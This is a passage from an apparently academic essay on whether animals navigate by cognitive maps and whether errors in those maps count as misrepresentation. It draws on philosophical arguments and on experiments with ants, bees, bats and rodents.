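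Delmore also places the 1948 paper in an old quarrel among behaviourists. Clark Hull, Tolman's main rival, had described the brain as an automatic switchboard that routes impulses to muscles and glands. Tolman had wanted a behaviourism that was "not a mere physiology" since 1922. Comparing the brain to a map control room let him insist, while remaining a behaviourist, that psychology had its own causes to study. His definition of a rat's expectation of food fits this reading, because it mentions only what the rat does in certain conditions.

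Other passages are harder to reconcile with this reading. In the 1948 paper, Tolman wrote that something like a map of the environment "gets established in the rat's brain" and finally determines how the animal responds, which a psychologist's diagram could not do. Delmore dismisses this as loose imagery, and Tolman did hedge by writing of a "cognitive-like map". In a manuscript from the same year, he also warned against assuming that his formulae refer to anything real. So there is good evidence that Tolman was an instrumentalist about his theories in general, but it is less certain that he never meant a map in the brain.

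If Delmore is right, Tolman did not commit psychology to representations. But Tolman's views don't settle what is in a rat's head, and O'Keefe and Nadel's more literal theory doesn't depend on them.

### Learning from mistakes

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that we need misrepresentation to explain how a sensible animal can fail. A dog searches the garden for a bone, not knowing that its owner has taken the bone away. The search is bound to fail, but the dog isn't being irrational. In outline, their argument is:

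1. The dog is rational, in the sense that it chooses suitable means to its goals.
2. If it is rational and represents its situation well enough, it will choose means that are likely to work.
3. It has chosen means that are not likely to work.
4. Therefore, it does not represent its situation well enough.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion, that the dog fails to represent its situation well enough, would also be true of a dog that represented nothing. Hutto could accept the conclusion and say that the dog's way of searching suited the garden while the bone was there and no longer does. To show that the dog misrepresents the garden, we need a reason to think that it represents the garden at all.

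Bielecka and Miłkowski find that reason in learning. They think that when animals learn from their mistakes and get better at reaching their goals, we explain the improvement by saying that the animals' representations have become more accurate. They don't count every adjustment as learning of this kind, and they exclude the Watt governor, as Miłkowski did before. But a more advanced controller could compare two independent readings of an engine's speed, and they hold that a system represents something only if it can track its own accuracy in some such way.

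They also argue that this happens in brain processes we aren't aware of. In some experiments, the experimenters masked signals so that people never consciously saw them, yet people learned to hold back a response when the signals appeared. If the brain corrects such errors without the person's knowledge, the errors must be in the brain's mechanisms and not just in the beliefs we attribute to the person.

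Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that a system can detect a mismatch and improve the match without representing anything. Their device with the keys shows that this is possible for simple trial and error, but the device learns nothing about the lock. Suppose the animal in the square room responds to its collision by losing the A–D link. It will then go from A to D the long way round. The same change will improve other trips, even if the animal has never failed on them, because it will also stop trying to get from A to C by way of D, or from B to D by way of A.

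Any explanation of why all these routes improved together has to mention that the links match the ways through the room again. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto can accept this, because they agree that a match can explain success. Egan can accept it too, and treat the word "corrected" as a gloss. Bielecka and Miłkowski admit that they can't persuade someone who thinks that learning is only a useful way of describing behaviour. But a sceptic who accepts that the animal learns by restoring a match on which its success depends already accepts everything that Shea thinks is needed for the old link to have been wrong.

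## Whether animals navigate by maps at all

The animal in the square room has a map only by assumption. If no real animal navigates by a map, the dispute over whether such maps are true or merely accurate has little to do with animals. Experimenters have looked for maps mainly by testing whether animals can do things that simpler ways of navigating don't allow.

### What a map predicts

According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most researchers agree that an animal with a map must at least represent several places in a single system of coordinates, so that it can work out a path between any two of them. It should therefore be able to take shortcuts it has never used, find a good detour when something blocks its usual route, and head for its goal after being moved to another part of its territory. For example, when researchers move experienced migrating birds off their route, the birds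 change course towards their usual destination, but birds on their first migration carry on in the same compass direction.

Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, argued that simpler abilities can produce behaviour that seems to require a cognitive map. An apparent shortcut may not be new, since researchers rarely know everywhere a wild animal has been. The animal may be using path integration, which also works on a detour because the animal keeps adding up its movements as it walks round an obstacle. Or it may recognise a landmark near the goal from a new angle, head for it, and finish the journey in its usual way. Carrying an animal in a closed box makes path integration useless, but the animal may still recognise a landmark when it gets out. In a study published in 1973, Emil Menzel had chimpanzees carried around an enclosure while an experimenter hid food. The chimpanzees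 later collected the food by shorter routes than the experimenter's, but Bennett replied that they may have walked towards landmarks they knew.

Path integration can even produce a shortcut between two places away from the nest. Suppose an ant remembers finding food 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its nest, and today its wanderings have taken it to a spot 30 metres due east of the nest. Subtracting its position from the position of the food gives:

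(30, 40) − (30, 0) = (0, 40)

The ant can now walk 40 metres north to the food along a line it has never walked before, without remembering any landmarks. *The internal maps of insects* argues that an insect with these abilities has, at least implicitly, a true geometric map, because it encodes its own position and the food's in coordinates centred on the nest. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can store several such vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. So whether path integration counts as a map depends partly on how many places we require an animal to store and how freely we require it to combine them.

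Bennett surveyed claims about insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans, and found no experiment that had ruled out both path integration and familiar landmarks. He recommended that researchers stop using the term "cognitive map". Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, count three studies that ruled out path integration, and in all three the animals took new routes. But Bouchekioua and Blaisdell explain these results without a map, by combining path integration with learned associations.

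An animal's failure to take a shortcut is also weak evidence that it lacks a map. In sunburst mazes, rats still preferred paths next to the practised one even when those paths led away from the food. Duvelle and Grieves found that rats did not prefer the neighbouring path that was more likely to cross the old route, which suggests they were not trying to rejoin that route beyond the block. Duvelle and Grieves think many of the rats were repeating a practised movement, which a rat could do even if it had an excellent map and did not use it.

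### The water maze

In 1981 the neuroscientist Richard Morris described a test in which rats swim in a round pool of cloudy water until they find a platform hidden just below the surface. They have to work out where it is from things around the room. When Morris released trained rats from a new point at the edge, they swam more or less straight to the platform.

*What Can We Learn About Navigation From Associative Learning?* (McGregor, 2020) reports a 1987 objection that Morris's rats may already have tried the route from the new starting point, because he could not stop them from trying many different routes during training. Horne and colleagues answered this objection in 2012 by placing rats directly on a platform in one corner of a rectangular pool, so that they never learned to swim to it. When the rats later had to swim, they tended to search in corners of the right shape, such as those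 with a long wall to the left of a short one. A rectangle has two such corners, diagonally opposite each other, and a rat can't tell them apart by shape alone.

These rats had no practised route to repeat, but they might have remembered what the walls looked like from the platform and swum around until they saw something similar. That would require a memory of one view but no record of how places are arranged.

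McGregor adds that learning theory has changed since Tolman's time, and psychologists now accept that animals associate one stimulus with another even without a reward. In one experiment, rats learned to find a platform using two sets of landmarks on different occasions. One landmark appeared in both sets. The experimenters then tested the rats with a new arrangement that left out the shared landmark. These rats searched more accurately than rats trained without a shared landmark, so they had apparently combined the two sets. McGregor thinks a chain of associations could explain this.

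On Shea's theory, such a chain might itself be a map, like the linked cells of the animal in the square room. A learning theorist's alternative to a map may therefore still have a correctness condition.

### Ants on stilts and stumps

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* are the standard example of animals that navigate without a map. Dhein (2023), in *The cognitive map debate in insects*, recounts how the Swiss zoologist Rüdiger Wehner watched one in Tunisia wander about until it found a dead fly, then run straight back to its nest, more than 100 metres away. To do this by path integration, an ant needs to measure both distance and direction, and it uses the sky to determine direction.

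In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether the ants measure distance by something like counting steps. Ants walked along a channel from their nest to food 10 metres away. The experimenters caught them there, then glued pig-bristle stilts to some ants' legs and shortened other ants' legs to stumps. Each ant then walked back along a parallel channel with no nest, and the experimenters recorded where it began to search for the nest.

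| Legs on the way home | Distance at which the ants searched for the nest |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10.2 metres |
| Stilts | 15.3 metres |
| Stumps | 5.75 metres |

When the ants later made the whole journey, out and back, on their altered legs, they judged the distance about right, as we would expect if they count steps. Suppose an ant walks 10 metres out in 1,000 steps of one centimetre. If its steps are one and a half centimetres long on the way home, 1,000 steps will take it 15 metres.

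An ant that gets home this way needs no map, because it keeps track only of its own position relative to the nest. In the terms used for the rat in the corridor, it has a position estimate but no layout beyond the nest itself. Yet the ant can apparently still be wrong. When an ant on stilts has walked 10 metres, it has come as far as the nest, but its estimate still puts the nest several metres ahead. Its step counter works as before, but each step now covers more ground.

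The ant's internal state could be described as representing distance, in which case it is wrong, or only the number of steps remaining, in which case it is correct. Shea's demand for a direct explanation favours the first description, since the number of steps helped ants get home in the past only because it correlated with distance. Egan would call either description a gloss. But Egan and Shea would disagree in the same way about a rat with a map, so the question of misrepresentation arises even for animals without maps.

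### Bees in the wrong place

The biologist James Gould claimed in 1986 that honeybees have maps, because they had flown directly between two feeding sites by what seemed to be a new route. Bennett notes that several groups either failed to repeat the result or could do so only when the bees could see prominent landmarks on the far side.

The German neurobiologist Randolf Menzel was among Gould's critics, but his own experiments changed his mind. In one, published in 2000, his group trained some bees at a fixed feeder and others at a feeder that circled the hive every three hours, then released bees from both groups at unfamiliar places. Bees from the fixed feeder flew in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. Bees from the moving feeder had no regular route to repeat, but they found the hive much faster than the experimenters expected.

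*The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes later experiments in which researchers caught bees leaving a feeder, released them elsewhere and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction and for the distance that would have taken them home from the feeder. After searching for a while, they flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although they could see neither when they set off.

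The first part of this flight is an error of position, much like that of a rat carried in the dark to another passage. The straight flight afterwards is the evidence for a map. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, offered another explanation: bees store landmarks separately, each with a vector pointing home. A lost bee that recognises two landmarks, L₁ and L₂, could average their home vectors and fly along

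(L₁H + L₂H) / 2

where H is the hive. The bee would get home without a record of how the landmarks are arranged.

Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) tested this explanation in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*. Bees tell direction from the sun, and use an internal clock to allow for its movement across the sky. If the clock is wrong, every vector that depends on the sun will point the wrong way. The experimenters anaesthetised bees for six hours to delay their clocks, then released them in a flat field with almost no visible skyline. On average, the clock-shifted bees set off 62 degrees away from the direction untreated bees took. A bee that made the same mistake on a 400-metre flight home would end up about 410 metres from the hive.

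But the clock-shifted bees recovered, and 19 of the 24 (79 per cent) reached the hive, compared with 11 of the 13 untreated bees (85 per cent). Both groups took about the same time. In another experiment, with a line of bushes in view, 10 of 12 clock-shifted bees and 7 of 8 untreated bees got home, and both groups set off in nearly the same direction. Cheeseman and colleagues concluded that the bees had stopped relying on the sun and were steering by a map of the terrain.

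The numbers are small for a claim that the clock made no difference. Cheeseman and colleagues calculated how strongly their first experiment favoured no effect on the proportion of bees that got home. The results favoured no effect by about 3.5 to 1 over a hypothesis that allowed for anything from no effect to a very large one. Against a hypothesis that allowed for a drop of at most 20 per cent, they were almost neutral, at 1.05 to 1. The experiment is good evidence against the large effect expected if bees rely on sun-based vectors, but it can't exclude a modest one.

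Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, objected that Cheeseman and colleagues had considered only one alternative to a map. An insect can also find its way by comparing what it sees with a remembered view and moving to reduce the difference, which requires neither the sun nor a map. Cheung and colleagues built a virtual model of the field and found that a view remembered from the feeder matched the view from two of the release sites best when a bee faced roughly towards the hive. They also suggested that the anaesthetic may have erased the home vector without shifting the clock. At least 8 of the 24 treated bees in the first experiment and 7 of the 12 in the second first flew in the direction of the feeder where they had trained.

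View matching is a serious alternative, but the two release sites were those of the second experiment, where the bushes were in view. The first experiment, with its nearly featureless skyline, is harder for view matching to explain. Cheung and colleagues rightly say that bees also see the ground, but they didn't test whether the ground would have been enough. Their account of the treated bees' first flights is also very flexible, since it allows a bee to head for the feeder, for the route between feeder and hive, or for any dominant feature of the landscape. Fred Dyer, who signed their letter, conceded more when he told Scientific American that the experiment was good evidence that bees don't add up vectors tied to the sun, though it did not convince him that they have a map.

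### Food in the middle of a lake

Gould also reported a result that seemed to show bees disbelieving one another. He trained foragers to feed from a boat in the middle of a lake. They danced when they returned to the hive, but hardly any other bees came to the boat. When the boat was near the far shore, other bees did come. Gould suggested that the bees that followed the dance had compared it with their map, found that it pointed to open water, and ignored it.

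In 2008 Margaret Wray and colleagues compared bees' responses to dances for food on a lake and on land. Contrary to an earlier result, they found that bees did not reject the lake dances. Rejection would have mattered for a theory of content, because it would have meant that a bee was checking one representation of a place against another.

Gould's observation also had another possible explanation. Counting bees at the boat shows only how many arrived, and some may have set out but turned back over the water. The failure to replicate the result doesn't show that bees lack maps, either. A bee might have an accurate map of the lake and still follow the dance, either because it never compares the two or because it relies more on the dance.

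### Why the dispute about insects persists

Dhein argues that the two sides largely agree on the definition of "map". Menzel thinks a bee combines what it has learned into one representation of the landscape, locates itself in it, and uses it to decide where to go. Wehner says the insect knows where to go but not where it is. On his view, separate processes each indicate a direction, and the insect combines these directions only when it acts.

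Suppose an ant's path integration favours going north and a familiar landmark favours going east, and path integration has twice the weight. The weighted sum is

2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 2)

so the ant walks about 27 degrees east of north. Experimenters have seen ants take compromise routes like this, and have used the angles to estimate the weights. If the ant goes astray, it would be misleading to say that it thought the nest lay 27 degrees east of north, because no single state of the ant puts the nest there.

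Dhein traces the disagreement to how the two men came to work on insects. Both took doctorates under the bee researcher Martin Lindauer in Frankfurt in 1967, and in 1990 they published a joint paper denying that ants and bees have maps. But Wehner kept to a German-speaking tradition that explained much insect behaviour by instinct and specialised senses, whereas Menzel read Tolman and studied learning. They also work on different animals. Wehner studies ants, which cross short stretches of ground where experimenters can control what they encounter, while Menzel studies bees, which fly for kilometres and learn quickly in laboratory tests. Wehner is wary of assuming that insects solve problems as people do, while Menzel is wary of underestimating small brains.

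As a result, experiments that impress one group seldom persuade the other. When Wehner's group showed that a computer model without a map could reproduce Menzel's results, Menzel accepted this but replied that the model's settings came from walking ants and that the brain does not necessarily use the simplest model. The Santa Fe Institute, where Dhein worked on this history, describes a sort of stalemate in which each side can explain the results with its own model.

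Dhein's history explains why neither side gives way, though not which is right. It also shows that philosophers should be careful about which experiments they rely on. Rescorla used research on bees to argue against Millikan's suggestion that insect representations combine a description with an instruction. He pointed to a clean division in bees between information and motivation, but Dhein objects that this division comes from Menzel's side of the dispute. In Wehner's model, an insect's motivation affects which of its memories can influence the insect at all. If that model is right, many insect memories fit Springle's idea of an inner instruction better than the idea of a map that can serve any purpose.

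### Fruit bats

The case for maps is much stronger in mammals. In 2020, two groups published tracking studies of Egyptian fruit bats in Israel. In one, Sivan Toledo, Ran Nathan and colleagues tracked 172 wild bats for a total of 3,449 nights over four years, recording more than 18 million positions, and mapped the local fruit trees. The bats rarely searched at random. They made long, straight flights to particular trees, often by shortcuts. The researchers also moved some bats to new starting points and simulated simpler strategies, and concluded that those strategies could not produce the same flights.

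Lee Harten, Yossi Yovel and colleagues addressed Bennett's worry that a wild animal's shortcut may not be new to it. They tracked young bats from their first flight outdoors and for months afterwards, so they knew where each one had been. The bats took shortcuts that were new to them.

Familiar landmarks are harder to rule out. A bat flying high above the ground can see a long way, and may recognise a hill or a tall building near its goal. But many of the trees are not beside such a landmark. To reach one of those from a new direction, a bat would need to know where the tree is relative to things it can see, which is already close to having a map. The remaining alternative is that it stores a separate view for each destination and matches them over long distances, which is possible but becomes less plausible as the number of trees and starting points grows.

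### A map in pieces

Even if mammals have maps, those maps may be fragmented and uneven. Most recordings of place cells and grid cells come from rats in small boxes, where the map seems to preserve distances and directions fairly well. In larger and more complicated spaces, the map looks more like a collection of fragments, some of which preserve distance much better than others.

In 2015 Hugo Spiers and colleagues let rats explore four identical compartments joined by a corridor. When they changed one compartment's walls from white to black, place cells' firing changed there but not elsewhere. When they removed the walls between the other compartments, firing changed there but not in the compartment they had left alone. Each compartment apparently had its own piece of map. In another experiment, grid cells at first repeated the same pattern in two adjoining boxes, then gradually formed a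 more continuous pattern across both.

A map's quality also varies within a space. In a maze of parallel corridors joined at alternate ends, grid cells kept their regular spacing along each corridor but not from one corridor to the next. In 1996 O'Keefe and Neil Burgess recorded place cells in a box with movable walls and found that the cells' firing fields moved only about half as far as the walls. If a wall moves 40 centimetres and a field moves 20, the field is 20 centimetres from where it should be, whether the cell represents a distance from the wall or a fixed position in the room. We can't say which mistake the map contains until we know which of these the cell represents.

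A mosaic makes a single accuracy score misleading. Suppose a rat has learned two square rooms, each with a different food at each corner of a square with sides of 2 metres. Its map of one room is exact. Its map of the other is exact too, except that it is turned through 90 degrees relative to the first, so every food in that room is 2 metres out of place. Over all eight places, the root-mean-square error is:

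√((4 × 0² + 4 × 2²)/8) ≈ 1.4 metres

A map with every food 1.4 metres out of place, each in a random direction, would have the same score. A rat using that map may go wrong everywhere, but the rat with two good fragments can find everything in both rooms, as long as it gets its bearings from local landmarks when it enters. It will go wrong only when it plans a route from one room to a particular food in the other.

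So it is more informative to ask how accurate each fragment is, and separately how well the map relates the fragments to each other. A map might represent distances within a room with some degree of accuracy, but its only information about how rooms are related might be which room leads to which, and that is either right or wrong. A theory on which all maps have accuracy conditions, or all have truth-conditions, may therefore fit one part of a rat's map better than another.

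It may also be unclear which map we are assessing. Changing a box's smell affects the firing of some place cells, and changing its colour affects others, so a rat can have several overlapping maps of one box. If one map shows food in a corner and another does not, there is no single answer to whether the rat's map is right about the corner. We have to find out which map the rat is using when it decides where to run.

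## Whether errors in the brain's map explain errors in behaviour

If an animal finds its way by a map, an error in the map should lead it to do what would have been right if the map had been correct. A rat whose map puts food a metre too far north should search a metre too far north, not at random. This prediction is worth testing because, as Miłkowski points out, some people who accept that the hippocampus contains a map do not accept that rats navigate by it.

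Two older experiments, described in *Philosophical Dimensions of the Morris Water Maze* (Dopkins, 2023), fit the prediction. Rats learned to find a hidden platform in a pool by using paper shapes on a surrounding black curtain. McGauran and colleagues then removed the platform and rotated the shapes by 180 degrees. The rats swam directly to where the platform would have been if it had rotated with the shapes, and searched there first. Wörtwein and colleagues rotated the shapes by 45 or 90 degrees and left the platform where it was. Their rats veered off in the direction of the rotation and took almost three times as long to find the platform as on their last training run.

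These rats made systematic mistakes, but nobody recorded their brain activity. More recent experiments compare the brain's signals with the animal's actual position or direction, or change the signals and watch what the animal does.

### Running home in the dark

Kevin Allen and colleagues at Heidelberg University designed a task that makes mice rely on path integration. A mouse leaves its home box, crosses a short bridge to a round arena 80 cm across, and searches for a lever. Pressing the lever releases a food pellet in the home box, and the mouse runs back to eat it. Many trials take place in complete darkness. The experimenters keep moving the lever, turn the arena between trials so that scent trails don't help, and play white noise to mask other sounds.

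In *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction*, Najafian Jazi, Tymorek and colleagues (2023) ran 13 mice through 4,453 trials of this task. The mice reached the edge of the arena a median of 4 degrees from the bridge in the light and 18 degrees in the dark, or about 3 and 13 cm along the edge. Mice running in random directions would have missed it by 90 degrees on average. In the dark, the errors were larger after longer searches, as expected if the mice were adding up their own movements.

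The experimenters then recorded 438 cells in CA1, one part of the hippocampus, in nine other mice. About a quarter of the cells fired when the mouse was on a particular side of the lever box, such as the north side, wherever the box happened to be. If a mouse's sense of direction is off by 20 degrees clockwise, such a cell should fire 20 degrees clockwise of its usual spot, and the mouse should set off 20 degrees clockwise of home. Of the 109 such cells recorded in the dark, 24 per cent shifted in the same direction as the run home, 3 per cent shifted in the opposite direction, and the rest showed no clear relation.

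The cells usually shifted by less than the mouse's direction did. That is what we would expect if mice also make steering errors that have nothing to do with their bearings. Suppose a mouse's bearings vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, and its steering varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If we plot the shift in the cells against the direction of the run, the slope of the line will be

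15² / (15² + 10²) ≈ 0.69

even if the cells match the mouse's bearings perfectly and every error in its bearings affects the run in full.

In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) used the same task to study grid cells in 17 mice. Grid cells normally fire at evenly spaced points across the floor, but during the task this pattern seemed to vanish. But cells that had fired together when the mice wandered freely still did so, and the researchers therefore suspected the pattern was moving about, not breaking up. They trained an artificial neural network to work out a mouse's movements from its grid-cell activity during free wandering, then used it to reconstruct the mouse's path on each trial of the task. The method was precise enough in 24 sessions with seven mice.

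In the dark, the pattern gradually rotated, and it had rotated further after long searches than after short ones. This drift predicted which way the mouse would run home. When the researchers measured drift while the mouse was at the lever, it correlated positively with the direction of the run in all 24 sessions. Drift during the search also predicted the direction of the run, so the run can't have caused that drift. Half the sessions came from one mouse, but the main results held without that mouse's data.

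Nothing moved while the mouse was out on the arena, so there was no reason for its record of where home lay to be out of date. The error was in its position estimate, specifically the direction it thought it was facing. If a mouse's sense of direction is off by an angle *θ* and everything else is right, it will run the right distance *d* in the wrong direction and miss its goal by 2*d* sin(*θ*/2). With an error of 18 degrees and a goal 50 cm away, it will miss by about 16 cm.

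The whole grid pattern also slid sideways when a mouse reached the lever, so that it lined up with the lever wherever the lever was on that trial. If the cells represented the mouse's position in the room, this slide would be a large error. But the mice still headed roughly for home, which suggests that whatever steers them does not respond to the slide as if the mouse had moved. After the slide, the cells' activity fits the mouse's position relative to the lever. The rotation leads the mouse astray but the slide apparently does not, so on a theory like Shea's we might count the rotation as an error and the slide as a change in what the cells represent.

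Both studies show only correlations. In an earlier experiment that Najafian Jazi and colleagues cite, Valerio and Taube found that drift in rats' head-direction cells also predicted errors in running home. That drift might rotate the grid pattern and, separately, send the animal in the wrong direction. The shift in the grid pattern would then accompany the animal's error without causing it. Peng and colleagues leave open whether path integration happens in the grid cells or before signals reach them.

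A map can also be the wrong way round. *Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus* reports recordings of place cells in a rectangular layout, where the map lined up with the rectangle at 0 or 180 degrees more often than at 90 or 270 degrees. A map turned through 180 degrees still has every distance right, but an animal using it would look for food in the corner diagonally opposite the correct one, a mistake rats often make in rectangular pools.

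### Changing the estimate by stimulating place cells

Experimenters have to change a signal to show that it causes a mistake. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, did this with mice in virtual reality. Each mouse ran on a wheel with its head held still while a projector displayed a virtual track two metres long. To earn sugar water, the mouse had to stop in a reward zone between 160 and 179 cm, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial.

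The experimenters identified each mouse's place cells, about 140 on average, and used lasers to activate chosen ones for a second whenever the mouse passed the 105 cm mark. In 12 sessions with eight mice, they activated cells that normally fired in the reward zone. The mice immediately licked more, although the reward zone was still more than half a metre ahead. On average only about 15 of the targeted cells responded. Licking increased more in sessions where more of these cells responded, and the number that responded accounted for 34 per cent of the variation between sessions. Activating a larger number of cells that were not place cells did not increase licking.

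In nine sessions with seven mice, the experimenters instead activated cells that normally fired near the start of the track. The mice did not lick more, but they ran past the reward zone more often. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the stimulation set back the mouse's estimate of how far it had run, and that the sights along the track did not fully correct it. The start zone is centred at about 35 cm, so stimulation at 105 cm would set the estimate back by 70 cm. Without correction, the mouse would expect the reward at about 240 cm, beyond the end of the track. The mice did not overshoot every time, and on some trials they stopped in the right place but failed to lick in time. This looks more like a conflict between the altered distance estimate and what the mice saw than a complete shift in where they took themselves to be.

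In both cases the immediate error was about position. The reward zone hadn't moved, but the mice behaved as if they were further or less far along the track than they were. The map's layout may also have changed later. After the stimulation ended, place fields that had clustered around the reward zone were more concentrated in the middle of the track. Mice whose reward-zone cells had been active at the wrong place also licked less in the real reward zone. Across 41 sessions of all kinds, bigger shifts in the place fields went with bigger falls in licking, but accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation.

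The increase in licking may simply be a trained response. In training, the reward-zone cells had always been active just before the mouse licked, so their activity might trigger licking as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. Some of these cells might also respond to reward rather than place, though Robinson and colleagues estimate that they activated only one or two such cells per session. The overshooting is harder to explain as a trained response, because no mouse had learned to run past the reward when its start-zone cells fired. But those cells had always been active while the mouse was running without licking, so a tendency to keep running could have produced the same result.

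### Silencing the hippocampus

In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) asked whether rats need the hippocampus only when they use a map-like strategy. The rats searched an arena with six sand-filled wells, one of which contained food, and the correct well changed every day. They found the right well in a first set of trials and had to remember it 90 minutes later.

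One group entered the arena from different sides, so they had to remember where the well was in the room. Another group always started from the same side within a session, so they could remember where to run relative to their own bodies. When the experimenters hid the room behind curtains, the first group's choices fell to chance and the second group's did not change.

The experimenters then silenced cells in CA1 with light while the rats waited in the start box. The nine rats that relied on the room chose significantly worse, but the eight that relied on their own bodies did as well as before. The light had no effect on 11 control rats whose cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. Silencing CA1 for the whole trial did not impair the rats' choices significantly more than silencing it only in the start box, which suggests that the hippocampus mattered most before the rats set off.

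This is strong evidence that CA1 contributes to map-like navigation, but it does not show that a wrong map causes wrong choices, because silencing removes a signal without replacing it with a mistaken one. We can't tell from the experiment whether the rats lost access to the layout, including the day's correct well, lost access to their own position, or couldn't plan a route to the well.

Recordings from other rats come closer to showing an error. In the ten seconds before a rat left the start box, cells that normally fired at one of the wells were often active. The well the rat would visit first was over-represented among them, even on trials when it was the wrong well. The same thing happened on the first trial of the day, when the rat had no information about where the food was, so the activity on that trial can't have been a mistaken memory of where the food was that day. It was more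 likely a guess or a plan, and a plan to try the north-east well isn't false if the well is empty. Gobbo and colleagues also describe the activity as planning. On later trials, the activity could be an error in the layout, with the rat misremembering which well held the food. To identify such an error, we would need a signal for where the food is that differs from the signal for where the rat is about to go.

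| Experiment | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Mice running home in the dark | Position estimate: the direction the mouse was facing |
| Reward-zone cells stimulated mid-track | Position estimate: too far along the track |
| Start-zone cells stimulated mid-track | Position estimate: not far enough along |
| CA1 silenced in the start box | Unclear: the map, or access to it, was missing |

The clearest evidence therefore concerns errors about position. If the rat that runs to the empty end of the passage has an error in its map, the error is about layout, and none of these experiments isolates a signal for that kind of error.

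### Dislocation, malfunction and misrepresentation

Dopkins argues that a good explanation of why rats succeed in the water maze must refer to something that also makes a difference when they fail. If rats found the platform by following their own scent trails, for example, turning the paper shapes would not send them the wrong way, because no trail leads there. Dopkins then compares three ways of explaining failure:

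- Dislocation: the animal's internal processes work as they did before, but the surroundings have changed.
- Malfunction: some part of the animal fails to do what evolution or learning gave it the function of doing.
- Misrepresentation: the animal has an internal representation that is false.

Dislocation works well as an explanation when experimenters move only the hidden platform. The rats swim to the old place, and we can explain their failure by saying that the platform is no longer there. Dopkins thinks dislocation can't explain the failure when experimenters turn the shapes, because we would have to say that the rat's information about the platform has become inaccurate, which is a difference in the rat. This seems mistaken. If someone demolishes a bridge, a street plan showing it becomes inaccurate without any change to the paper. Similarly, a rat could keep the same record of where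 the platform is relative to the shapes, and turning the shapes would make that record wrong. So the same failure can involve both dislocation and misrepresentation.

Neither the mice in the dark nor the stimulated mice are cases of dislocation, since nothing in their surroundings moved. Malfunction seems more promising, but whether something has malfunctioned depends on its function. Dopkins imagines cells that fire whenever a landmark is straight ahead and the platform is to the right, which always happen together in training. After the experimenters turn the landmark, the cells still fire when it is straight ahead. They have malfunctioned if their function was to indicate the platform, but not if it was to indicate the landmark, and we can't tell from the training which function they had. The drifting grid raises a similar problem. It failed if its function is to track the mouse's direction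 in the room, but if its function is to add up the movement signals it receives, it may have added noisy signals correctly.

Some errors do look more like breakdowns. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* describes rats that had to stop at a remembered place on a circular track. As a rat runs, its place cells fire in rapid sequences, covering a stretch of track in a fraction of the time the rat takes to run it. When rats approached the wrong stopping place, these sequences were less compressed than on correct trials. We would not expect this difference if the rats' brains had represented the wrong place the same way they normally represent the right one.

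Dopkins counts something as misrepresentation only if the representation is made of parts with fixed jobs, has a content the animal itself could grasp, and is simply true or false. Dopkins doubts that the signals in a rat's brain meet these conditions. Place cells change what they respond to, and because rats can't talk, we have no good test of what they can grasp. Rats' errors also vary in size. When the shapes turn by 30 or 90 degrees, the rats veer by about the same angle. Dopkins concludes that calling the rats' information more or less accurate is more informative than calling it false.

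To predict which way the rat will swim, we need to know the content of its map, namely where it places the platform. It isn't enough to know that the map is false, or that it is inaccurate by 30 degrees in an unknown direction. Someone who thinks maps have truth-conditions can say that the map falsely places the platform to the south-east, and that the rat will therefore swim south-east.

### Was the map wrong, or did the signal drift?

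A sceptic can describe what the mouse does in the dark without mentioning what its map represents. Small errors in the signals from its muscles and inner ear add up and rotate the grid pattern by 20 degrees. The mouse's motor system responds to the rotated pattern, so the mouse reaches the edge of the arena 20 degrees from the bridge. Saying that the map was also wrong seems to explain nothing more.

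But to say that the signal has "drifted" is already to compare it with the room. The grid cells keep much the same relations to one another whether or not the pattern has rotated, so we could not detect the rotation from those relations alone. To predict where the mouse will end up, we need to know how the pattern lines up with the room. A sceptic like Egan can include this alignment in the theory and still deny that the pattern is correct or incorrect in itself.

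One advantage of saying that the map was wrong is that we can predict the animal's mistake in the same way whether the cause was turned shapes, accumulated noise or a laser, by asking what would have been right if its estimate had been correct. Describing each chain of causes separately would leave out what the cases have in common. The sceptic can also capture this by saying that in each case the animal acts on a signal that no longer matches its surroundings, but that explanation no longer relies on drift alone.

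An experiment could still rule out the simplest causal story, on which the signal merely triggers a practised response. Suppose mice learn to run from the lever to their home box, 30 cm away, for food, and to a spout 60 cm away in another direction for water. On each trial, a tone after the lever press tells the mouse which is available. In the dark, before the tone sounds, the experimenters change the signal by a known amount. The possible explanations then predict different mistakes:

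| What the change does | Miss at the home box, 30 cm away | Miss at the spout, 60 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the mouse's sense of direction by 20 degrees | 10 cm | 21 cm |
| Moves its estimated position by 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Alters only the practised run home | 10 cm | 0 cm |

Researchers can make such precise changes in an artificial neural network, but they are much harder to make in a freely moving mouse. Robinson and colleagues had to hold the mouse's head still. In a more practical version of the experiment, researchers would leave the signal unchanged, measure how far the grid had drifted by the time the mouse reached the lever, and test whether that drift predicted errors on runs to both places. This would show whether one faulty estimate could account for both sets of errors, though it would not prove that the grid caused them.

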